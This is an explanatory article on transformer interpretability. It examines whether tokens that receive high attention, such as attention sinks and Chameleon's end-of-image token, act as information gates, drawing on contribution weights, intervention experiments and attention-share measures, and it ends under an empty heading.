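# Whether High Attention to a Token Makes It an Information Gate in a Transformer

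## What attention weights are and what an information gate would be

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are small units of input such as words, parts of words or patches of an image. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are the vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that at first describes only that token and changes from layer to layer. Attention carries information from one position to another using attention weights, which researchers can extract and plot. In many plots, a handful of tokens receive a large share of the weight from almost all the others. One might guess that information must pass through those tokens to reach the output, so that each works as a gate. Whether that is right depends on what the weights measure and what "gate"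 means.

### How attention moves information

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) later rewrote its arithmetic in a form that makes information easier to follow. In this form, the vector at each position, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers so far have added to it. A typical layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Information from an image can therefore reach a later word only through attention, in one step or several.

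The attention part consists of heads that run in parallel. Within one head, learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. Take an attending token i, the one that reads, and an attended token j, the one that i reads from. The head multiplies i's query with j's key (a dot product) and divides by the square root of their dimension, which gives a score sᵢⱼ. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

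Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over every token m that i can attend to. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one attending token always add up to 1. In a language model a causal mask also keeps tokens from attending to anything that comes after them. Vaswani and colleagues did this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the corresponding weights come out as zero. The head then forms a weighted sum of value vectors:

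rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An output matrix converts rᵢ to the right size, and the head adds the result to the residual stream of token i.

Token j therefore passes the product Aᵢⱼvⱼ to token i, and the attention weight is only one factor in it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of this product, because analyzing the weights alone ignores the vectors they multiply. This omission matters most for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content would explain.

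The head computes the value vector at position j from the residual stream, which after the first layer contains whatever earlier heads have written there, so the word or patch at that position doesn't fix the vector. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream at one position is often set aside for information about other tokens. This makes a gate conceivable, because the stream at a punctuation mark, or at a marker that means only "the image ends here", can come to hold a summary of everything before it.

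### Attention received and attention paid

"High attention" could describe the token that attends or the token that receives attention, but only the second reading is informative. The table gives invented weights for one head and four tokens.

| Attending token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Weight on token 4 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | – | – | – | 1.0 |
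| Token 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – | 1.0 |
| Token 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Token 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total received | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

The softmax makes the attention weights that each token gives sum to 1. The weights that a token receives, which form a column, need not sum to 1, and token 1 receives 3.2 of the 4 units available. Token 1 is therefore highly attended, meaning that it has a large attention mass, which is the attention weight a token receives, summed or averaged over attending tokens, heads or layers. Under a causal mask, a plain sum over attending tokens favours early positions, because four tokens can attend to token 1 and only one can attend to token 4. Averaged over the tokens able to attend, the masses of tokens 1 to 4 are 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

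The literature's terms make it easy to get the direction of information flow backwards. Elhage and colleagues call the attended token the "source" and the attending token the "destination", which follows the flow of information. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how image content reaches text, draws its arrows the other way. Its "text → image" means that text tokens attend to image tokens, so information moves from image to text. The paper also contradicts itself when describing how it blocks attention, because the formula stops "source" tokens from attending to "target" tokens, while the sentence around it has the targets attending to the sources. The terms "attending" and "attended" avoid this ambiguity.

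### Chameleon and the word "native"

The question arises in image-to-text transfer in Chameleon, a 2024 Meta model that takes in and produces both images and text. Text tokens that follow an image attend strongly to several tokens, including [EOI], the end-of-image token that comes directly after the image.

Serra and colleagues argue that [EOI] is a gate in Chameleon, and they connect this with Chameleon being a "native" multimodal model. By native they mean a model trained from scratch on text and images together, without a pretrained language model or a text-aligned image encoder, that can generate both. They count all other multimodal models as non-native, including those adapted from a pretrained language model, such as LLaVA, and those that can only output text.

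Other papers define native models differently. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) also requires training from scratch, but the models it calls native produce only text, so Serra and colleagues would count them as non-native. *MIBench* (2026) uses training from scratch as its criterion and classifies Chameleon and Emu3 as native. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a transition from late fusion, where separate components are joined near the end, to early fusion, where one transformer handles all kinds of token alike. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) sort models by what the transformer receives: finished features from a dedicated encoder, discrete image codes (Chameleon), or lightly processed patches (Google's Gemma 4 12B).

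The distinction matters because a claim about "native models" is only as broad as the sample behind it. Serra and colleagues tested Chameleon, in two sizes, and Emu3, but no patch-fed models.

### What the claim of a gate contains

An information gate, or narrow gate, is a token through which most of a stated kind of information must pass to reach stated receiving tokens, with no adequate route around it. The definition bundles three claims:

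1. The token holds the information. Its vector differs between inputs in the way that matters, for instance between a picture of a flamingo and one of an owl.
2. The receiving tokens take the information from there.
3. No bypass route is adequate. If the receiving tokens could not read the suspected gate, they would not get enough of the same information by other paths.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. In Janus, one of the non-native models that Serra and colleagues examined, the [EOI] vector is rich in information about the image from the earliest layers on. When they stopped the text from attending to [EOI], the score on a standard set of questions about images stayed at 0.51. When they cut off the image tokens instead, the score fell to zero. The first claim therefore holds for [EOI] in Janus, but the third fails. [EOI] is not a gate, because enough information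 reached the text by other paths. The experiment does not settle the second claim, since the text may get no information from [EOI], or it may get information there that it also gets from the image tokens.

The third claim is the hardest to establish, because bypass routes can have several steps. Suppose the input is a photograph followed by the words "This animal is a". The last word can attend to the image tokens directly. It can also get image information from the word "animal", which may have attended to the image tokens a few layers earlier. A plot of the last word's attention to the image would miss that second route. Most routes carry some information, so anyone who calls a bypass inadequate needs to say how much performance an adequate one would preserve.

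### Five things to fix before testing

The claim "token X is a gate" becomes testable once the experimenter specifies the information, the senders, the receivers, the layers and the inputs.

A claim that a token is a gate needs to specify the kind of information, because a token may be the only channel for one kind and irrelevant to another. For example, one summary vector might well hold an animal's species, which is a single fact about the whole image, but it might not hold the position of a small object in a corner. The claim also needs to name the senders, because the borders between groups of tokens are partly a matter of convention. When Serra and colleagues block attention to "the image", they leave [EOI] out of that group, although it sits right at the image's edge. Blocking [EOI] as well would be a different experiment, even though it could be described in the same words.

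There is evidence from video about both the receivers and the inputs. *From Vision to Language* (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-VL a video with two candidate answers, stopped individual words in those answers from attending to the video, and measured how the probabilities of the candidates changed. The results suggest that visual information enters mainly through words that name visible things. Blocking only the final token's attention to the video would leave those routes open. The pattern also varied with the type of question. For questions about the order of events, the effect rose and fell irregularly from layer to layer, so a gate found with one type of question may be absent with another.

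The choice of layer matters just as much. Ogata and Nakashima added heavy random noise to the vectors of all image tokens after one chosen layer, left all other positions alone, and asked the model whether the thing in the picture was alive. Without noise, Chameleon got 87.1% of 124 images right. With noise at any layer from 0 to 7, it scored 64.5%, no better than always giving the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 68.5% with noise at layer 8 and 91.1% at layer 11. By that depth the information had evidently moved to other positions, so Chameleon's image tokens would appear indispensable in a test of the early layers but dispensable in a test confined to later ones. In Gemma 4 12B the change comes near layer 23, so a range of layers chosen for one model cannot be assumed to suit another. The result does not show where the information went. It could have gone into a single gate or into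 many text tokens.

Fixing all five makes a claim specific enough to test. For example, a claim about Chameleon could be that, when a photograph of an animal is followed by "This animal is a", the animal's identity gets from the image tokens to the text tokens only through [EOI], at any layer.

### Gates that designers impose

Some models have gates that their designers built by removing extra connections in the attention mask, which is also used to enforce causality. *Memory Transformer* (2020) included a variant in which the elements of a sequence cannot attend to each other. Special memory tokens attend to the whole sequence, and the elements then attend only to the memory tokens. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) inserted "gist" tokens after a prompt and blocked all later tokens from attending to the prompt itself, so they could get its content only through the gist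 tokens. *VoCo-LLaMA* (2024) did the same for images, and in *Hybrid Token Compression for Vision-Language Models* (2025), text can receive visual information only through a single token.

A mask of this kind guarantees the third claim if it covers every receiving token in every layer. If even one text token could attend to the image, the others could get image information from that token and bypass the bottleneck. The mask does not guarantee the first two claims, because the bottleneck token might learn to hold nothing useful, in which case the model would do badly. But if the model answers questions about images well with all other routes closed, the information must have come through the bottleneck.

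The robot-control model *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) largely follows this logic. It has 32 bottleneck tokens between perception (camera images and the instruction) and the tokens that generate movement, and a mask prevents the movement tokens from attending to perception directly. Its developers found that imposing the mask from the start can make training unstable, so they applied it at random, with a probability that rose from 0 to 1 over the first 10,000 steps. When the finished model plans a movement, it discards the stored keys and values of the perception tokens and keeps only those of the bottleneck. The bottleneck is a gate only for information from perception, though, because the current state of the robot's body enters on the movement side and doesn't need to pass through it.

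In *Bottleneck Tokens for Unified Multimodal Retrieval*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a search model with four bottleneck tokens between a query and a target text that the model had to predict. A mask stopped the target tokens from attending to the query. Without it, the researchers warn, the target tokens can copy from the query and leave the bottleneck tokens unused. Removing the mask lowered the overall score on 78 datasets from 59.0 to 57.9. The drop fits their explanation, but it is small, it almost vanishes on video (39.9 to 39.8), and they did not measure how much information bypassed the bottleneck tokens. A second training objective acted on those tokens directly, which may be why they stayed useful without the mask. The safer conclusion is that adding a token meant for summaries does not by itself stop information from taking other routes.

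As in Sun and colleagues' unmasked version, nothing in the architecture of an ordinary trained model forces information through a suspected gate. Chameleon's architecture, for example, lets a text token attend to all 1,024 image tokens at every layer. If [EOI] is a gate there, it is because training left the other connections carrying little information, and only experiments on the trained model can establish that.

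### Sufficient and necessary

A condition is sufficient for a conclusion if the conclusion holds whenever the condition does, and necessary if the conclusion never holds without it. For example, being a square is sufficient but not necessary for being a rectangle, while having four sides is necessary but not sufficient.

Inferring that a token is a gate because it is highly attended treats high attention as sufficient. One highly attended token that is not a gate is enough to refute this, and Chameleon's 32nd image token looks like such a case. Highly attended tokens could still be more likely to be gates, and high attention could still be necessary, meaning that every gate is highly attended. Refuting necessity would require a gate that receives little attention. The formula for the head's output allows for such a gate, since a small weight on a long value vector can still contribute a great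 deal.

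## Why a highly attended token can pass on nothing

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. A token with a large weight therefore contributes very little if its value vector is very short. Even long weighted vectors can cancel in the sum if they point in opposite directions. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, which accounts for short value vectors but not for cancellation.

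### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, proposed a measure that takes in direction as well. Write ṽⱼ for the value vector of token j after the output matrix has converted it to the size of the residual stream, and oᵢ for the sum of all the products Aᵢⱼṽⱼ, which is what attention adds to the attending token i. The contribution weight of token j is then

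cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, Aᵢⱼṽⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = Aᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

Angle brackets stand for the dot product and double bars for length. The middle expression is how far token j's product extends in the direction of the output, as a fraction of the output's length. The right side factors this fraction into the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output's length, and the alignment of the value vector with the output. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

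Because the products sum to the output, the contribution weights of all attended tokens sum to 1, as attention weights do. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative or greater than 1. One can calculate them for a single head, or for all the heads of a layer together by taking oᵢ to be the layer's total attention output.

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to token A, whose value vector is (−0.1, 0), and 0.2 to token B, whose value vector is (1, 0). The output is 0.8 × (−0.1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.12, 0).

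| Attended token | Attention weight | Value vector | Relative length | Alignment | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.83 | −1 | −0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | (1, 0) | 8.33 | 1 | 1.67 |

Token A receives four times as much attention as B, but its only effect is to cancel part of B's contribution. Ranking the two by attention would therefore give the wrong order. Ranking them by the length of their products (0.08 and 0.2) would give the right order but wouldn't show that A reduces the output.

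Because the measure divides by the output's length, it can become misleadingly large when the products nearly cancel. If A's value vector were (−0.24, 0), the output would shrink to (0.008, 0), but the contribution weights would be −24 and 25. The layer-wide version is safer for heads that add almost nothing, because the output of the other heads usually keeps the denominator from getting that small.

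### A large contribution is not information

Now suppose token A has the value vector (0, 2) on every input. Token B has (1, 0) if the picture shows a flamingo and (−1, 0) if it shows an owl. With the same attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the output is (0.2, 1.6) for the flamingo and (−0.2, 1.6) for the owl. The squared length is 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6 in both cases. Token A's contribution weight is therefore 2.56 / 2.6, or 98.5%, and token B's is 1.5%.

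The outputs for flamingo and owl differ only in the first coordinate, which comes entirely from token B. Token A supplies nearly all of the output but none of the information that distinguishes the two. A contribution weight measures how much a token adds to the output on a single input, whereas information depends on how the output changes between inputs. A vector that is the same for every input adds nothing to that change, however large its norm. It acts as a constant that later layers may still depend on, so blocking token A could impair the model without removing any information.

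The attention weights can vary too. If token A received 0.8 of the attention for flamingos and 0.6 for owls, the second coordinate would be 1.6 or 1.2 and would reveal the class. But A's key is constant, like its value, so the difference would have to come from the attending token's query or from the keys of other tokens. Token A would still fail the first requirement for a gate, because it would hold no information about the picture.

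### How much attention explains in Llama

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how closely attention tracks contribution in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 32 passages of educational web text through the model and sampled 5 million data points across tokens, layers and heads. They fitted the contribution weight as a constant multiplied by one of its factors, or by the product of two. The table gives the share of the variance in contribution that each fit explained.

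| Factors in the fit | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Relative length | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Alignment | 3.6% | 51.8% | 2.8% |
| Attention × relative length | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Attention × alignment | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative length × alignment | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

Among tokens other than the first, attention is the best single predictor of contribution, but it explains less than half of the variance. Adding alignment raises this to 83.4%, a much larger improvement than adding length. For the first token, attention explains almost none of the variance, while length and alignment alone explain 72.5%. The pooled figure of 5.5% is lower than the separate ones, probably because a single constant has to fit both the first token, which gets a lot of attention but contributes little, and the other tokens,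 which behave very differently.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, attention alone explained 6.0%, 8.5% and 45.5%, so the pattern does not depend on the kind of text. All three factors together would explain 100% by definition. However, the regressions cover only one model, and they show how contributions are made up without testing whether those contributions affect the model's answers.

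The averages show the same gap. In Llama-3.1-8B the first token receives 0.708 of the attention and supplies 0.142 of the output, about a fifth of what its attention suggests. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters the figures are 0.632 and 0.243. (The paper prints the 8B model's averages for a 3B model as well, which looks like a copying error.)

### Why softmax leads to attention sinks

The first token in Llama is a typical attention sink. It is usually a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker with no content of its own. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models. Other sinks are punctuation marks, separators or patches of plain background in an image.

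The usual explanation is that softmax makes a token's attention weights add up to 1, so the token cannot attend to nothing. Yet many heads are useful at only a few positions. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, points to a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. A head in Llama 2 7B spreads its attention over many tokens when the input is computer code, but attends to the first token when the input is text from Wikipedia. When such a head has nothing to add, its attention has to go where it has little effect. Researchers call this a no-op, short for "no operation".

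Ran-Milo proved that a softmax model needs a sink to solve one task of this kind. The input starts with BOS, followed by tokens with random contents, one of which is marked as a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS. At every other position, it must output zero.

As the error of a one-layer model approaches zero, its attention weight on BOS must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. The output at those positions must be zero, so if the model gave a fair amount of attention to other tokens there, their value vectors would have to be close to zero. But the model uses the same value vectors at the trigger, where they must differ from one another for the average to be correct. The model can meet both requirements only by putting nearly all the attention at non-trigger positions on BOS, whose value vector can be close to zero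 because the average never uses it.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees such a weight only in at least one layer and at one position. The task is also much simpler than language. Still, the cause is clearly the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, because a variant of attention without that requirement solves the same task with no attention on BOS.

Experiments that loosen the constraint agree with the proof. Su and colleagues describe Softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights can add up to less than 1. It cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) kept the softmax and changed only the training objective of an eight-layer model. When the model was trained to predict at every position, the first token received 31.6% of the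 attention. When it was trained only on the final answer, the share fell to 4.9%, and the model retrieved facts about as well in both cases (32.0% and 33.3%). This fits the no-op account, since a model trained on the output at only one position has little need for no-ops at the others. But the 31.6% is an average of three training runs that gave 45.5%, 40.5% and 8.9%, so even training on every position does not reliably produce a strong sink.

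### Why the value vector must be small

A token that absorbs attention from everywhere is harmless only if its value vector is small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, state this as a lemma. Let the sink receive at least 1 − ε of the attention, let V be the length of the longest value vector, and let the head's output be no longer than δ. The other tokens share at most ε of the attention, so together they can supply a vector no longer than εV. The sink's own product is at least (1 − ε)‖vₛ‖ long, and it cannot exceed what the output and the other tokens account for. Hence

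‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives all the attention and the output is exactly zero, the sink's value vector must be zero. If the sink receives 90% of the attention and the output is still zero, its value vector can be at most 0.11 times as long as the longest value vector. At 70% the limit is 0.43, so the sink's value vector can be larger and still be cancelled by the other tokens' contributions.

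Measured value vectors of sinks are indeed short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the value vector of the sink, the first token, with the typical one in the same head, in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. It reports that the sink's vector is 3 to 10 times shorter, though its medians, between 0.05 and 0.30 of the typical length, allow a factor of up to 20. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in parallel. The average lengths were 2.36 against 7.60 in one model and 3.15 against 7.79 in the other.

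The first token's small value vector seems to be tied to its role as a sink, not simply to its position. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) gave the softmax of a small language model an extra option for attending to nothing. Attention on the first token fell to 0.5%, and the token's value vector grew to 0.99 times the typical length.

A sink with a short value vector can still have a long product of attention weight and value if it receives enough attention. If the sink's value is a fifth as long as a typical one and it receives 0.7 of the attention, its product is 0.14 times the length of a typical value. The product for an ordinary token with a weight of 0.05 is only 0.05 times that length. Mudarisov and colleagues counted which token supplied the longest product at each position. In about 60% of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B and half of those of Gemma-7B, it was most often the first token.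 In the other three models, at least half of the heads most often got their longest product from a token that was neither the first nor the attending token itself. It is therefore an open question whether a sink's remaining value matters.

### Passive sinks or active cancellation

On the passive view, a sink's value is close enough to zero to ignore, so a head that attends mainly to a sink is switched off. Some researchers have removed such heads to save computation. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tested whether these heads are redundant in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. They removed one head at a time and measured how well the model resisted hallucinations, such as reporting sounds that only the picture suggests. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 improved the overall result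 by 1.36%, while removing another with a score of 0.78 made it 3.91% worse.

The experiment is evidence that not all such heads are redundant, but it does not show that the sink's value has any effect. A head can attend to the sink at most positions and still do something vital at the others, as the apostrophe head does. Removing the head removes both its attention to the sink and its work at those other positions.

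Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the attention sink, here the first token, plays an active role. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens point slightly in a common direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them. The first token's value vector points slightly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2 to the rest. They hypothesize that a head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, that these contributions add up because they share a direction, and that the sink's value cancels some of the total. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same opposition in all five of their models, with typical cosines between −0.1 and −0.2. They too describe the sink as performing a "learned subtraction" and not a pure no-op.

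The direction alone does not prove that the cancellation affects the model's predictions. To test this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone kept the attention weights unchanged and multiplied the sink's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30, where the sink appears. They measured perplexity, which rises as next-token predictions get worse, on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the value vector shrank. If the sink only absorbed attention, shrinking a vector that is already small should have made little difference.

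This is good evidence that the sink's value affects predictions, and it rules out the simplest version of the passive view. It is weaker evidence for cancellation, because later layers can come to depend during training on any vector that is always present, whether or not it opposes the others. Shrinking such a vector would also raise perplexity.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also point to the length of the head's output, which they approximate as

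‖oᵢ‖ ≈ √(α²‖ṽ₁‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

Here α is the attention weight on the sink, κ is the length of the other tokens' average value, and γ is the dot product of that average with the sink's value. The output is shortest before α reaches 1. They reason that the minimum should come at α = 1 if the sink were only a place to put spare attention.

But the formula gives a minimum below α = 1 even without any opposition. If the sink value is one fifth as long as the average of the other values and at right angles to it, the output is shortest at α = 0.96. If the cosine between them is −0.5 instead, the minimum moves to α = 0.89, and the output there is about a fifth shorter than at the right-angle minimum. Opposition therefore shortens the head's output, but a minimum below α = 1 is not evidence of opposition.

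A further test has a similar problem. With the sink in place, the shortest head outputs lay outside the range of directions that contains 90% of the other tokens' values. When the researchers set the sink's value to zero, those outputs moved inside the range. This shift is largely arithmetic, because without the sink the output is a weighted sum of the other values and would normally lie among them.

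The two views are more compatible than they sound. The softmax gives every permitted token a nonzero weight, so the other tokens' values always contribute something to the output. To bring the output to zero, the sink's value has to equal the average of the others multiplied by −(1 − α)/α. At α = 0.9, that is a vector one ninth as long as the average and pointing the opposite way. A sink that receives most but not all of the attention therefore needs a short, opposed value to be a good no-op. The measured cosines suggest that real sinks only partly meet this requirement.

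In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that changes to a model's design or training could suppress sinks without making it worse at modelling language. A model trained with a sink can still depend on it.

### Sinks that matter but carry no information

The first token in a language model's input can affect every prediction without carrying any information about the text that follows. Under a causal mask it can attend only to itself, so if every input begins with the same BOS marker, the value vectors at that position are identical for every text, in every layer. BOS is then constant in the same way as the example token with value (0, 2). The rise in perplexity in the value-scaling experiment therefore cannot have come from losing information about the passage, because BOS held none. This argument does not apply to Chameleon's [EOI], which comes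 after the image and can attend to it.

Sinks later in a text could in principle hold information about earlier tokens, since they can attend to them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why their vectors are still often nearly constant. In an early layer, the feed-forward part adds enormous numbers to a few entries of the sink's residual stream, in almost fixed proportions. Later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those entries. Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector to a standard length, which shrinks the other entries to almost nothing. The keys and values that the heads compute from it therefore barely vary, and the sink acts like a fixed parameter of the model.

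Intervention experiments also found near-constant sinks in vision transformers, which process images. Fesser and colleagues identified two groups. Some sinks had values less than a fifth as long as normal, and setting these to zero changed the final representation of the image very little. Others had values of normal length and added roughly the same vector to every attending token, which the researchers call broadcasting. Setting those values to zero changed the representation considerably. But replacing them with the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing them with an ordinary token's value, so most of what these sinks broadcast was the same for every image.

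*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports an even larger difference in a robot-control model. Replacing the direction or length of the BOS token's value vector changed the robot's actions by at most 0.003 on the paper's scale, while setting the whole vector to zero changed them by 0.238 and made the robot more successful.

Fesser and colleagues also trained a small two-layer model on random inputs to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every position. The selected token became a sink with a value vector of ordinary length, and what it broadcast changed with every input instead of staying constant. On an attention plot, this sink forms the same bright column as one that passes on nothing.

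## Finding candidate tokens: attention received and information held

An attention plot alone does not show what a token passes on, so researchers usually start looking for a gate by measuring how much attention each token receives and how much information about the input its vector holds. Serra and colleagues expect a candidate to score high on both. Neither measurement changes the model, so an experimenter can take both for every token and save the slower interventions for the few candidates that remain.

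### Measuring attention from text to image

Serra and colleagues measure what share of the text's attention to the image goes to each image position. For one layer with H heads, the share of position j is

fⱼ = (1/C) × (1/H) × Σₕ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾

The inner sum runs over all text tokens i after [EOI], and the outer sum over the heads h. Position j can be anywhere in the image part of the prompt, up to and including [EOI]. The constant C makes the shares of these positions add up to 1. For animal pictures, the researchers computed the measure on 10,000 prompts, each an ImageNet photograph followed by the words "This animal is a". They used 100 photographs from each of 100 classes.

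Every part of this formula affects which tokens stand out, starting with the choice of attending tokens. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, used a prompt of about 20 text tokens to ask LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in a picture. In the heads that mattered most, they cut individual text tokens off from the image. This had a large effect only for the "ASSISTANT" label at the end of the prompt and the colon after it. When only these tokens could get information from the image, the answer kept 97.7% of its score. A sum over all text tokens would therefore include many words whose attention to the image has little effect on the answer.

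Measuring only the final token can miss earlier steps. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. The model identified the matching panel at the word "star" in layers 15 to 21. The panel's location then passed from that word to the colon before the answer, mostly in layers 19 to 23, and the model used it there to read the letter from the image. The colon's attention to the image would show the model reading the letter but not identifying the panel.

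### What averaging hides

An average over heads can hide a token that one head attends to strongly. For example, in a layer with 32 heads, one head might give 90% of its image attention to token X and 10% to token Y, while the other 31 give nothing to X and 10% to Y. If all heads give the image the same total attention, X averages 2.8% of the image attention and Y averages 10%.

Real heads differ a lot in how much of their attention goes to the image, and the formula sums the weights before normalising them, so heads that mostly attend to text contribute little. If the head that reads X puts 5% of its attention on the image and the others put 50%, X's share drops to 0.3%.

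Something close to this happens in Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave the model six-panel comic strips, asked about each panel in turn and recorded how much each head attended to that panel. They selected the 100 highest-scoring of the 1,152 heads. When they forced these heads to attend to a different panel, the model's answer described that panel in 83.1% of cases, against 16.7% by chance. The highest-scoring heads are concentrated in layers 20 to 28. Even if all 100 were there, a plain average over the 288 heads in those layers would mix them with 188 others.

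Gandikota and Bau deliberately used raw attention weights. Normalisation can make a head that gives the image almost no attention look like a perfect tracker, if that small amount goes to the right panel. It therefore helps to list the largest raw weight that any single head gives a suspected gate token, next to the token's average share.

Averaging over layers has a similar effect. Serra and colleagues keep the layers separate, but *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages over heads and then over all layers. This suits its purpose of comparing whole regions of the input. A token that receives 60% of the image attention in four of 32 layers and none in the others would average 7.5%.

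The screen also averages attention over pictures. A token that is always in the same place, such as [EOI], keeps its full share in that average. But a patch that shows the animal's head is in a different position in every photograph, so the attention it receives is spread over hundreds of positions. The screen therefore works well for gates with a fixed position but misses nearly all tokens that matter because of what they show.

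### A share of image attention is not a share of all attention

Suppose a text token gives 0.70 of its attention to the BOS marker, 0.20 to other text and 0.10 to the image, including 0.06 to one image token. That image token receives 60% of the image attention but only 6% of all attention. Normalizing with the constant C removes this difference by dividing by the total attention the image received.

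The same problem arises when researchers remove BOS from their plots. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) sets all attention to BOS to zero before aggregating, and describes this as common practice. This makes the plots easier to read but hides how little attention the other tokens received in total.

Some models give images very little attention. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B four worked examples, each with an image and text, and measured the last token's attention to them. The image tokens received negligible attention in every layer, so even 60% of it would be tiny. *When Language Overrules* (2025) attributes low attention per image token to image tokens being numerous and redundant.

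A model can, however, depend on an image that receives little attention. *When Language Overrules* also reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B tended to attend least to the image tokens on the questions where removing the image hurt accuracy most. The total attention to the image is best reported alongside the shares as context, but it doesn't measure how much the model depends on the image.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that avoids part of the problem. It divides the average attention per token in one section of the input by the average over the whole input, so a value of 0.6 means tokens in that section get, on average, 60% as much attention as the average token in the input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens received less attention per token than text tokens in every layer, though the gap narrowed in deeper layers.

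The same comparison works for a single token. If text tokens attended equally to all n image positions, each position would receive 1/n of that attention, the uniform share. For Chameleon's 1,024 image tokens plus [EOI], the uniform share is about 0.1%. Serra and colleagues plot a token separately if its average share is above 1%, roughly ten times the uniform share in Chameleon. In an input with 16 image positions, the uniform share would be 6.25%, so a token with 5% would be above the 1% threshold but below the uniform share.

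### Attention shares in Chameleon, Emu3 and LLaVA

Three tokens receive large shares of the image attention in Chameleon-7B, which has 32 layers. According to the NeurIPS 2025 version of Serra and colleagues' paper, [EOI] receives 40 to 50% in layers 2 to 6, the 32nd image token peaks at more than 60% in layers 5 to 10, and the last image token receives 66 to 86% in the middle and final layers. Another version of the paper puts the 32nd token's peak around layers 8 to 11.

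The shares in a layer add up to 1, so these tokens can only dominate in different layers. Where the last image token has 86%, [EOI] can have at most 14%. Anyone looking for a gate in the attention plot of a late layer would therefore pick the last image token and miss [EOI].

In Chameleon-34B, most of the image attention goes to [EOI] and the first and last image tokens. In Emu3, it goes to [EOI] and the tokens that encode the image's size. [EOI] is the only special token that is prominent in all three models, which is mild evidence in its favour. The others may receive attention because of how each model arranges its input.

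The non-native LLaVA-OneVision has no comparable peak. Its special tokens receive little of the image attention, and a large part goes to ordinary tokens inside the image. Serra and colleagues plot all tokens below the 1% line as one group, "internal image", which can be mistaken for a single dominant channel. If 1,000 tokens together receive 70%, the average token receives only 0.07%. Janus and Pixtral, another non-native model, show the same pattern as LLaVA.

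### What a token could hold

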